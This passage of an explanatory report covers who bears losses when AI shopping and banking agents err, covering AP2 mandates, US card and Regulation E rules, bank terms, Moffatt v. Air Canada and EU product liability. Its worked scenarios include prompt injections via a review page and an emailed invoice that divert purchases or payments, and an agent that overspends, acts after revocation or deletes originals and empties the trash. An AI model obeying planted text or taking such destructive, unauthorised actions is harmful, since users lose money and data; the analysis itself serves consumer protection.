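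"By Friday" has no direct equivalent, because version 0.2 defines a limit on the payment date but none on the delivery date. Developers can add new kinds of limit, but a shop that doesn't recognise one must treat it as failed. The shop can then ask the user to approve the purchase directly, which is safe but defeats the purpose of delegating it.

### What a bank can check

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the wallet to verify the payment mandate before it releases a payment token. If a card network takes part, it must verify the mandate too. The customer's bank may also receive the payment mandate, and could then see that a $165 charge exceeded a limit of $119.99. It couldn't see that the shoes were for tennis, because the product details are in the checkout mandate, which goes to the shop.

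AP2 separates the two so that a bank doesn't learn everything its customers buy. In a dispute, someone has to bring the mandates and receipts together and recompute the hashes. Version 0.2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep these records, how a bank should obtain them or, as Luitel points out, who bears the loss. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference, also describes how a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

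Version 0.2 doesn't cover how one shopping agent passes a mandate to another, which is probably its most important omission for multi-agent services. An orchestrator that uses a specialist agent to buy the shoes has no standard way to pass on the user's permission with its limits intact.

Mandates also work only if both sides support them. In UCP, a related standard for shopping by agents, the AP2 feature is active only when both the shop and the agent's platform offer it. A Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents like these to keep real-time records of what they do for users, but according to Luitel, it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

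In April 2025, Visa announced Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard announced Agent Pay, both of which give approved agents payment tokens in place of card numbers. Visa added the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help shops tell approved agents from malicious bots. As announced, these schemes put more emphasis on identifying the agent and protecting the card, while AP2 sets out the user's permission in more detail.

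### What US credit card holders can dispute

The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, the federal rule that implements it, give US credit card holders several rights. Card networks add chargebacks, a private process in which the customer's bank reclaims a payment from the shop's bank. A different law covers debit cards.

| Route | When it applies | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use | The buyer had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit | Liability of no more than $50, and usually zero under the networks' policies |
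| Billing error | The charge was unauthorised, or the goods didn't arrive as agreed | An investigation, if the user writes within 60 days of the statement, and the right to withhold the disputed amount meanwhile |
| Claim against the shop | The user has tried to settle a valid complaint with the shop. The purchase usually has to be over $50 and in the user's home state or within 100 miles | The right to raise the complaint against the card issuer, up to the amount still unpaid |
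| Chargeback | Fraud, non-delivery, goods not as described, and other grounds in the network's rules | A refund, if the bank accepts the dispute and wins it |

Apparent authority is likely to cause the most trouble. A buyer has it if the cardholder's conduct would lead a shop to reasonably believe the buyer had permission. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and an Alabama appeals court held that the $50 limit on liability for unauthorised use didn't protect the cardholder.

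An AI agent that overspends resembles the associate in some ways. But the rule on unauthorised use refers to a "person" other than the cardholder, and a court might treat software as the cardholder's own tool. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections "murky".

### Four disputes over one pair of shoes

Suppose the user was absent and had signed AP2 mandates for a list of shoes from two shops, with a maximum of $119.99. They paid with an ordinary credit card.

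**The agent exceeds the limit.** It pays $165. The wallet should have refused the payment, so its check must have failed or someone must have skipped it. The mandates prove both the limit and the breach. The user's claim of unauthorised use is stronger than Martin's, because the companies handling the payment had the limit in a form they could check. The user should return the shoes unworn, since keeping them would mean benefiting from the payment. The loss should then fall on the wallet, the bank or the shop, though AP2 has no rule for choosing among them. If the limit had existed only in a chat with the agent, the shop and the bank would never have seen it, and the user would be much more likely to bear the loss.

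**The agent stays within the limit but buys the wrong kind.** It pays $110 for white tennis shoes it put on the list by mistake. The mandates prove that the user approved a list containing those shoes. The shop delivered what the agent ordered, so there is no billing error and no good ground for a chargeback. The user can return the shoes if the shop allows it, but may lose the postage. If the sale was final, they lose $110 unless the AI provider compensates them. The original request for running shoes would help them complain to the provider, but version 0.2 doesn't require the mandates to include it. Luitel recommends preserving the request alongside the limits for this reason.

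**The shop's agent misdescribes the goods.** It lists white running shoes, but cream fashion shoes arrive. If the signed checkout includes the description, it proves what the shop promised. The user can claim that the goods didn't arrive as agreed, and the bank can file a chargeback because they weren't as described. The shop should bear the loss. The evidence is weaker if the shop's agent told the user's agent that the shoes were "suitable for marathons" but left this out of the checkout, because the user then also needs the messages between the agents.

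**A prompt injection diverts the order.** Hidden text on a review page tells the agent to buy from a fraudulent shop. AP2's designers assume nobody can prevent such attacks, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and try to limit the damage. Here the payment should fail, because the fraudulent shop isn't on the user's list.

But the hidden text could instead tell the agent to buy approved shoes from an approved shop and send them to the attacker's address. Version 0.2 defines no limit on delivery addresses, so every check could pass, and the records would show a valid purchase by the user's own agent. The user could argue that the attacker had no authority and that the user got no benefit, but the shop could reply that the agent's valid signature gave it good reason to accept the order. US law hasn't settled who would win. Having the user approve each purchase might not prevent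 this, since the launch reports on ChatGPT Wallet mention the items, total and card on the review screen but not the delivery address.

### American Express's promise to cover mistakes

Fortune (2026) reported that on 14 April 2026 American Express announced a kit for developers of shopping agents and purchase protection for errors by registered agents. Tearsheet's *Micro Case Study* gives an example of an error that can occur even when the user has authorised a booking: a user asks for a "quiet hotel room under $250" and gets one beside a busy street.

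The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* set several conditions:

- The user must pay with a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent's developer must have registered it and connected it to the company's kit.
- American Express must have received the user's authenticated "purchase intent" from the agent.
- The purchase must deviate from that intent or involve another eligible error.
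- The user must first start a return with the shop, where possible.

The cover includes the full price and other reasonable charges that the user incurs directly. American Express's head of innovation told This Week in Fintech that the company stores the intent and uses it to help approve the transaction. This solves much of the evidence problem, because the company that decides the dispute already has a record of what the user wanted. However, customers have less privacy, since American Express learns more about their plans than a bank that receives only an AP2 payment mandate.

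Whether the user is protected depends heavily on what counts as their intent. If the agent sends "white running shoes, under $120, by Friday", tennis shoes clearly deviate from it. But if the agent sends only a basket of tennis shoes that the user approved, the purchase matches and the protection may not apply. American Express calls ChatGPT Wallet the first integration of its kit, but that doesn't establish that the protection covers Wallet purchases or that OpenAI shares the original request.

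| What went wrong | Likely result with an ordinary credit card | Likely result if American Express's conditions are met |
|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeds the limit | User has a good claim if the limit was in a mandate | American Express covers it |
| Agent buys the wrong kind | User bears any loss that a return doesn't recover | American Express covers it if the stored intent included "running" |
| Shop misdescribes the goods | Shop bears the loss | Shop bears the loss through an ordinary dispute |
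| Prompt injection diverts the delivery | Unsettled | Unclear whether this counts as agent error |

Users should also check that the cover has started, because PYMNTS's *American Express to Back Purchases Made by Customers' AI Agents* described it when it was announced as something the company would offer "in the future". Tearsheet reports that American Express called the protection "industry-first", which suggests that Visa and Mastercard had no equivalent in April 2026.

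Such cover needn't be expensive. Suppose an agent gets one purchase in 200 wrong, the average purchase costs $200, and shops fully refund four in five of the mistaken purchases. The cover then costs an average of $0.20 per purchase, while a shop typically pays a few dollars in card fees on a sale of that size. If the agent got one purchase in ten wrong, the cover would cost $4 and could use up the whole fee. A card company therefore has good reason to accept only agents whose reliability it can monitor.

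### Who should pay for an agent's mistake?

Apart from American Express's promise, there is no agreement on who is liable for an agent's mistakes. PYMNTS reports that a New York enforcement attorney told the conference that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. PayPal, in a post about AP2, ties accountability to "real-world entities such as the user, merchant or the issuer", not the agent. Its examples do not include the company that built the agent. TechSpot reports that under Target's updated terms for an AI shopping assistant, customers might have to pay for items it orders by mistake.

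The attorney has the better argument in cases like the tennis shoes. The shop did nothing wrong, the bank couldn't see the request, and the user may have had no realistic chance to catch the error. The provider can find out why its agent confuses tennis shoes with running shoes and fix the problem for everyone. If a card company reimburses the customer instead, the provider will have less reason to improve its agent unless it loses money or its registration over repeated mistakes.

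## Bank terms that make customers answer for their agents

A credit card holder can withhold a disputed amount while the bank investigates, but a transfer takes money out of the customer's account. If an agent transfers money to the wrong person, the customer has to recover it. In autumn 2026, several of the largest US banks adopted terms that make customers responsible for such losses. A 1978 federal law limits what those terms can do, although nobody has settled how it applies to software.

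### How the banks responded

Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* relays a report by the news site Axios that, by October 2026, banks had found AI agents in customers' accounts, some of them trying to make transactions. In some cases, an agent called the bank directly. An agent that signs in with the customer's username and password looks much like a person. The bank also can't tell whether the agent is following its instructions or exceeding them.

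Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo began blocking agents. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, adds Citi to the list and notes that the blocks started a week before the Axios report. But a block can't stop an agent that the bank mistakes for its customer, so what happens to the losses still matters. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, describes how the banks dealt with them:

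| Bank | When | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 27 October | Barred third parties from signing in with a customer's details. Customers who let an outside AI in anyway take on all risks and losses, even from actions nobody intended |
| Bank of America | 27 October | Warned customers not to give agents their login details |
| Citi | Mid-November | Made customers bear the loss even if the AI tool leaks their login or a hacker takes it over |
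| PNC and Citizens | Mid-November | PNC changed its terms, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message |
| Wells Fargo | 24 November | Treated an agent's instructions as the customer's own and required proof that a customer had withdrawn an agent's access |

### What Wells Fargo's customers accepted

According to Wells Fargo's notice to customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), anyone who kept using the bank's online services after 24 November accepted the new agreement without having to sign anything. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, puts the number of digital customers at roughly 70 million and notes that the new section on agents also covers business banking.

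**Instructions.** The notice tells customers that requests from an agent "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The agreement, as Faisal quotes it, is firmer and deems such requests "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". A customer who read only the notice might expect the bank to look at each case. The words "initiated" and "authorized" also matter because, under federal law, whether a transfer was unauthorised depends largely on who initiated it and with what authority.

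Wells Fargo accepts no duty to check an agent's authority, and it doesn't monitor or review what agents do. Customers have to watch their own agents and are responsible even when an agent exceeds its instructions.

**Revoking access.** The customer must withdraw the agent's access in time, keep proof, and show it if the bank asks. The customer remains responsible until the bank hears that the agent's authority has ended. Colliander reports that American Banker, the trade newspaper that broke the story, said Wells Fargo appeared to be the first bank to tie liability to such proof. A spokesperson told the newspaper that customers can grant and withdraw access outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see when they do.

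The bank may restrict or block certain outside AI tools. A block prevents some losses but can cause others. For example, a customer who relies on an agent to pay a bill on its due date could be charged a late fee if the bank blocks the agent that morning.

Wells Fargo's section on agents covers only tools from other companies. A separate change makes customers responsible for anyone they allow into their accounts, including what that person does through the bank's own AI tools. Citi's new terms also leave out its own agents, according to Colliander.

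Wells Fargo already had similar rules for people. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) lets a customer appoint a delegate, such as an adult child who helps with bills. The customer is responsible for all of the delegate's transactions, even those the customer "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits it. But a delegate has a separate username and password, and the bank can limit some users to viewing the account. The bank also knows who the delegate is and can end their access itself. These safeguards don't apply to an agent that uses the customer's own login.

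### How the other banks' terms differ

JPMorgan's terms are stricter than Wells Fargo's about sharing a login with an agent. A JPMorgan customer who does this breaks the agreement even if nothing goes wrong. Wells Fargo allows it but reserves the right to stop it.

Citi's terms go furthest on hacking. An older sentence in Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026) also makes customers responsible for every transfer request issued in their name, "whether or not authorized", if the bank carried it out in good faith and under the agreement's terms.

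That sentence applies only as far as the law permits, and Colliander found the same reservation in Wells Fargo's and JPMorgan's terms. Customers therefore can't tell from the terms alone what they would lose.

### What the law protects

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, the federal rule that implements it, cover most electronic payments from consumers' accounts, including debit card purchases. A transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it.

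The main exception applies when the customer has "furnished" someone with a card, code or other means of access. That person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. The official commentary on Regulation E applies this even to someone who exceeds their authority. For example, a customer who lends a relative a debit card for groceries has no claim against the bank if the relative buys a television.

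When a transfer is unauthorised, the customer's loss depends on how quickly they report it:

| What the customer does | The most they can lose |
|---|---|
| Tells the bank within two business days of learning that a card or login is lost or stolen | $50 |
| Tells the bank later than that | $500 |
| Doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it | Everything a thief takes between day 60 and the report, in addition to any loss above |

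The higher limits apply only to losses that the bank can show an earlier report would have prevented. Suppose a customer learns on a Monday that a thief has their login but doesn't report it. If the thief takes $2,000 that afternoon, the customer loses only $50, because a report made at the Wednesday deadline would have come too late to save the money. If the thief takes the $2,000 a week later, the customer loses $500. Carelessness doesn't change these limits, even if the customer wrote a PIN on the card.

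The bank must also investigate errors that a customer reports within 60 days of the statement. It normally has 10 business days to decide, but it can take up to 45 days, or 90 for some transfers, if it credits the account in the meantime. It may hold back up to $50 of that credit, so a customer disputing a $2,000 transfer would have at least $1,950 back during a long investigation. If the bank finds no error, it can reverse the credit but must explain why.

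Two further rules in the Act limit what banks can achieve with new terms. The Act forbids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it, so a bank can't use its terms to define an unauthorised transfer as authorised. In a dispute over liability, the bank must also prove that the transfer was authorised.

These protections don't cover business accounts, so a freelancer whose agent uses one depends much more on the bank's terms. They also exclude most domestic wire transfers. International wires have their own rules, and Wells Fargo's agreement gives consumers 30 minutes to cancel one for a full refund. A customer who quickly notices an agent's mistake may therefore find it easier to recover an international wire than a domestic one.

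### Is an agent a "person"?

Under Regulation E, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer furnished access to the person who made it. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation. An AI model is neither, so this exception doesn't seem to cover customers who give an agent their login. But the definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires a person other than the consumer to have initiated it. If the agent is only a tool, the bank can argue that the transfer falls outside this definition because the customer initiated it, much as someone who mistypes an account number initiates a payment to the wrong place.

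The bank can also argue that the customer furnished the agent's provider with access to the account, and that the provider counts as a person because it is an organisation. A customer who gave their password to a bookkeeping firm would be responsible for the firm's transfers, and an agent running on a provider's computers does similar work. Wells Fargo's agreement lists a username and password among the means of access to an account.

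Customers can reply that the provider supplies software and doesn't use the account itself. Few people would say that saving a password in a browser gives the browser's maker permission to move money. This argument is stronger when the login comes from a password manager and the AI model never receives it, as when OpenAI's dots use 1Password. The bank's best answer is that an agent, unlike a browser, chooses whom to pay.

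The result may therefore depend on where the agent runs. OpenClaw, for example, runs on the user's own computer, so the customer may not have furnished anything to an organisation. It would be odd if that changed who bears the loss, since the bank receives the same instruction either way.

The exception is harder to apply when agents from several companies work together. Suppose a customer gives a login to one provider, whose orchestrator passes it to a payment agent from a second company. The exception covers access furnished by the customer, who has never dealt with the second company. The customer could argue that the payment agent's transfers are unauthorised, while the bank could argue that the first provider had permission to involve another company. Colliander notes that neither regulators nor courts have yet decided even the simpler question of whether a single agent counts as a person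 to whom a customer has given access.

### Who bears the loss of a $2,000 transfer

Suppose a customer gives an agent the login to a personal account so it can pay household bills. This agent has fewer restrictions than OpenAI's dots, which make the user take over to transfer money. In each case, $2,000 leaves the account by an ordinary electronic transfer, the recipient keeps it, and the customer reports it to the bank the same day.

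| What happened | Customer's loss under Wells Fargo's terms, taken literally | Likely loss under federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Agent misreads an instruction | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Thief hijacks the agent with planted text | $2,000 | $50 or less, or $2,000, depending on how a court sees it |
| Thief steals the login from the agent's provider | $2,000 if the thief acts through the agent | $50 or less |
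| Agent acts after the customer disconnected it but before the bank heard | $2,000 | Probably $2,000 |
| Agent acts after the bank heard, but the customer kept no proof of disconnecting it | Possibly $2,000 | Probably $50 or less |

**The agent misreads an instruction.** The customer asks it to pay a roofer called Sam Lee, and it pays a different Sam Lee from the customer's contacts. The customer bears the loss under either reading of the terms. If the agent is a tool, the customer initiated the transfer. If the provider counts as a person with access, it exceeded its authority, as the relative did with the television. The bank made no error, because it sent the money where it was instructed to. A signed mandate naming the roofer would prove the agent's mistake, but wouldn't necessarily make the bank pay for it. The customer can only try to recover the money from the provider, whose liability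 is a separate question.

**The agent is hijacked.** A thief hides instructions in an emailed invoice, and the agent follows them and sends the thief the $2,000. The customer can argue that the thief initiated the transfer without permission. The case resembles malicious software that secretly sends money while a customer is logged in to their bank. That transfer is unauthorised because the customer hasn't given the software's author access.

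The bank can compare the agent to a relative who has the customer's debit card and is tricked by a con artist into paying. The customer gave the relative the card, so the bank owes nothing. By the same reasoning, the bank owes nothing whether the agent was hijacked or made a mistake, because in both cases an agent the customer chose sent a payment the customer didn't want.

The customer has the better argument. A relative can judge whether to believe a con artist's story, but planted text works because the agent fails to tell a stranger's instructions from its user's. Still, the thief never held the login, and a court could reasonably give that more weight.

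The case is much clearer if a thief steals the login from the provider and signs in directly. Regulation E's commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised when the person making it got the means of access by robbery or fraud. Citi's clause on leaked logins is therefore the most likely to conflict with federal law if the bank applies it to consumers' ordinary transfers.

**The agent acts after the customer revoked its access.** The customer disconnects the agent in the provider's app on Monday, but a helper agent is still signed in to the bank and sends the money on Wednesday. The bank has a strong claim that the customer is responsible for the transfer unless the customer had also told the bank about the revocation before Wednesday. That notice ends the exception for furnished access and leaves the bank with a weak claim.

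This also largely answers a question that Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, put to American Banker about what happens if a customer can show that they ordered the agent to stop but it carries on. The order protects the customer against the bank only if the bank knows about it. Once the bank does, the customer shouldn't have to prove anything about the provider's app, because the Act requires only notice and puts the burden of proof on the bank. It is still sensible to keep a dated copy of the notice and change the password.

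### The case for the banks

Banks have a good argument that they lack the information to judge an agent's payments. They receive a valid login and an instruction to pay, but they can't see what the customer asked the agent to do or test every agent a customer might choose. The customer selects the agent and benefits from it. If banks had to cover its mistakes, they would recover some of the cost from customers who never use an agent.

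The argument works well for the payment to the wrong Sam Lee, which no bank could have recognised as a mistake, but less well for hacking. A bank can compare a payment with the customer's past behaviour and hold it if the recipient looks suspicious, and it already does this to catch thieves who sign in with stolen passwords. If customers bear all the losses from hijacked agents, banks have less reason to extend those checks to agents.

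The banks also have a commercial interest in keeping other companies' agents out. Colliander points out that agents could move customers' savings to whichever account pays the most interest, which would make deposits more expensive for banks. An agent that moved $20,000 from an account paying 0.1% to one paying 4% would earn its user an extra $780 a year. Luca Cian, a professor at the University of Virginia, told Wired that banks are locking out other companies' agents while building their own.

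### The case for customers

*Tell Big Banks*, a petition by the campaign site Civic Shout, asks five banks to require explicit approval before an agent moves money and to let customers revoke access immediately. It also calls for prompt investigations, clear procedures for dealing with losses, and warnings about the risks of giving agents access.

Customers cannot test an agent any better than banks can, and they have far less money to absorb a loss. A duty to monitor every action also suits them badly. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, told Wired that consumers approve goals rather than individual clicks.

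Broad terms can also harm people whom the law protects. Under Wells Fargo's agreement, customers use an agent "AT YOUR OWN RISK", and a customer who reads that may never report a hijacking. The reservation about applicable law doesn't help much, because few customers know what protection Regulation E gives them. If they don't report a theft within 60 days of the statement that shows it, they can lose protection against later thefts.

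Requiring customers to approve every transfer would prevent many losses, but the experiments with Claude Code suggest that people stop reading requests when they see too many. Giving each agent a separate login would address more of both sides' complaints. The bank could then recognise the agent, let it pay only listed bills up to a set amount, and switch it off as soon as the customer asked. Wells Fargo already offers much of this for human delegates. Some banks may be moving in this direction, since Beliūnas reports that some of the banks that block agents are helping to design official access for Meta's agents.

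### Regulators and courts

PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December 2026 that regulators were reviewing whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers liable. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining major banks' terms. Neither report describes a finding or a penalty.

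California wants to fill the gap left by Washington's retreat from overseeing consumer finance, according to PYMNTS's *California Moves Into Federal Consumer Protection Void Under Chopra* (2026). Rohit Chopra, named in the title, used to direct the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation E. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that federal banking agencies spent much of 2026 placing AI agents outside their guidance. State attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction.

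A state could challenge a clause as deceptive if it leads customers to believe they have lost a right they still have. The state would not first have to settle whether software is a person. Citi's clause on hacked agents looks more vulnerable to this challenge than Wells Fargo's rule about giving notice, which partly follows the Act.

Lawyers expect disputes over agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. In the closest existing case, which involves human hackers, New York's attorney general sued Citibank over its treatment of customers whose accounts thieves had emptied by wire. In January 2025, a federal judge ruled that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act could cover part of a wire transfer that a consumer requests online. Other courts may not follow this early ruling, but it could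 matter to anyone whose agent can send wires.

A customer with a $2,000 loss may find it hard to bring a test case. Wells Fargo's agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration, where a decision doesn't bind courts in other cases, and customers waive the right to join a class action. The Act requires a bank that loses to pay the customer's reasonable legal fees, which makes a small claim more practical. But arbitrators could decide many such claims without giving other customers a public answer.

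## When the supplier must pay: Moffatt v. Air Canada and European product liability

A customer whose agent pays the wrong roofer probably can't get the money back from the bank, but can still claim against the company whose software made the mistake. The best-known decision on such a claim is Moffatt v. Air Canada, which concerned the airline's chatbot.

### A refund the airline didn't offer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid full price for two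 one-way flights, applied within a week and later sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused the refund.

Rivers (2024) decided the dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the idea, finding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

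Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts:

1. **Duty.** Air Canada owed its customer reasonable care because it was selling them a service.
2. **False statement.** The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy.
3. **Carelessness.** The airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also couldn't explain why customers should check one part of its site against another.
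4. **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had no reason to think the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot.
5. **Loss.** Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the discounted flights would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The award seems to be C$10 too low, because the two tickets cost C$1,640.36 but the decision uses C$1,630.36.

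The ruling has limited force as precedent. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision and that courts don't have to follow it. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described the decision as low-level and its analysis as rather superficial. Air Canada also defended itself badly, giving the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot and relying on contract terms without producing them. A company that could show careful testing or a clear contract clause might do better. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

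In 2026, a German court similarly treated AI-generated search summaries as the search company's own statements, after two publishers complained that the summaries falsely linked them to fraudulent business practices. That judgment wasn't yet final.

Moffatt helps a user whose agent deals with an airline's agent if the airline's agent gave a false answer, but not if the user's own agent misread a true one. Reliance could also become harder to prove. In Moffatt, a grieving customer didn't have to compare two web pages, but an airline might argue that an agent able to read the whole site in seconds should have noticed the contradiction.

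### When an agent's purchase binds its user

US contract law also holds customers responsible for what their software does. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or respond to transactions without a person reviewing them. Under section 14, two such programs can make a contract even if no person knew what they did or read the terms. A family therefore can't get out of a hotel booking just because its agent made it without anyone checking.

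Section 10 lets an individual undo a transaction if they made an error while dealing with a seller's electronic agent and the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must tell the seller promptly after discovering the error, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have used or benefited from it. The seller can't remove this right in its terms.

For example, someone who types 22 tickets instead of 2 can cancel if the site charges the card at once. They lose this right if the site first shows a page with "22 tickets" and the total, because they could have corrected the mistake there.

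The rule fits less well when the user's agent types the 22, because Section 10 refers to an error "made by the individual". The user can argue that the agent is only a tool, so its error is theirs. The seller can reply that no individual was dealing with its system. I think the user has the fairer argument, since it would be odd to attribute the agent's purchases to the user but not its errors. But winning that argument wouldn't help much, because most shops have a review page and the agent will have clicked through it.

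Another part of section 10 may be more useful. It covers cases where both sides agreed on a security procedure for catching errors but only one followed it. The side that followed it can avoid the effect of any error the procedure would have caught. For example, a shop that agreed to check AP2's signed mandates but didn't might be unable to hold the user to the order.

In other cases, the ordinary law of mistake applies. It mainly helps the buyer when the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. An airline might suspect a mistake if a family of four ordered 22 seats, but a booking for the wrong month looks like any other booking.

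### Software as a product in Europe

Under product liability, the injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. A manufacturer pays if its product was defective and the defect caused the harm. The EU has had such a rule since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. Directive 2024/2853, set out in the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), settles this by treating software as a product, whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand is also a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes. The directive covers free services supplied by a business but not open-source software made by volunteers. A company that builds such software into a commercial agent is still liable for its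 defects.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the company presented the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and how other connected products may affect it. A warning can't make an unsafe product safe. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A provider therefore gains little by warning that its agent may act unpredictably.

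**Changes after sale.** Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software within their control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. This exception matters for agents because an agent that has behaved well for six months may fail the day after its provider changes the model.

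Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. It can also require the defendant to present that evidence in an understandable form rather than as raw logs. Courts must keep these orders proportionate and protect trade secrets. The defendant has to disclose only evidence it has, so a claimant can get a record of each agent's inputs only if the defendant kept one.

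The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but the Directive makes this easier through several presumptions. The defendant can try to rebut each one.

| What the claimant shows | What the court then presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
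| An obvious malfunction in normal or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both |

The last row matters most for multi-agent systems. A claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works or why its workings make the case hard to prove.

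### Which countries have the new rules

The Directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction changed the date from the original 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The law firm found in August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had completed their national laws. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly visible progress.

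Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). That makes at least four countries that have passed such a law. Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. Northern Ireland must also implement the Directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

The delays matter because a directive doesn't normally give consumers rights against a private company until their country turns it into national law. A family in Vienna may have to rely on Austria's 1988 act for now.

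It is also unclear when a service that changes every few weeks was "placed on the market". OpenAI's dots reached the European Economic Area on 2 December, a week before the cut-off, so OpenAI could argue that the old rules apply to them. However, a substantial modification, which can come from an update or an AI system's continuous learning, creates a new product. Where safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment didn't foresee and also adds to the danger. Giving a dot the power to delete files might qualify, but a faster model probably wouldn't. According to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), court decisions will probably take some time to clarify the rules in practice.

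### Nine thousand family photographs

Suppose a family in Hamburg buys a household agent that came onto the market in January 2027. Company A sells it under its own name, Company B supplies the orchestrator, and Company C supplies an agent that tidies files. The family asks the household agent to remove duplicate photographs from the home computer, but it deletes 9,000 originals and empties the trash. A recovery firm retrieves 6,000 of them for €900.

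The Directive covers the destruction of data that people don't use for professional purposes, including the cost of restoring it. The family can therefore claim the €900. If a free backup had held all the photographs, there would probably be no loss to compensate. If a parent also used some of the pictures for paid work, the claim for those pictures would fail, because the rules exclude data used even partly for professional purposes. A claim for Lemkin's business database would have failed for the same reason.

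The 3,000 lost photographs are harder to value. Birthday pictures have little market value, and the Directive leaves compensation for distress to national law. Germany's draft followed its general civil-law principles, according to the law firm Covington (2025), and those mostly limit such compensation to harm to a person, such as an injury. The family may be reimbursed for the cost of data recovery but receive nothing for the pictures that could not be recovered.

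Proving a defect should be fairly easy. An agent that deletes originals when its user asked it to remove duplicates has obviously malfunctioned, so a court could presume the defect. The malfunction would be less obvious if the family had asked the agent to "clear out old photos". They would then have to argue that the public expects any file-tidying agent to keep deleted pictures recoverable for a while. That expectation seems reasonable, since a trash folder is easy to provide.

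The family doesn't need to know which agent failed, even though that is often the hardest fact to establish. Company A is liable for the whole product, including defective parts it built in. Company B or C is also liable if a defect in its part made the product defective. If several companies are liable, the family can claim the full €900 from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. If Company A has gone bankrupt, Company C may have to pay the full amount. Company C can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from Company A's design or instructions, for example an instruction to empty the trash after every job.

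This protection is weaker if the family connected Company C's agent themselves. Company A doesn't become responsible for another company's software merely by making a connection technically possible or not forbidding it. The family could still argue that Company A's product was unsafe because the company should have expected such connections. A service that links to thousands of outside apps will probably lead to disputes about this boundary, since its provider may have approved some connections and merely allowed others.

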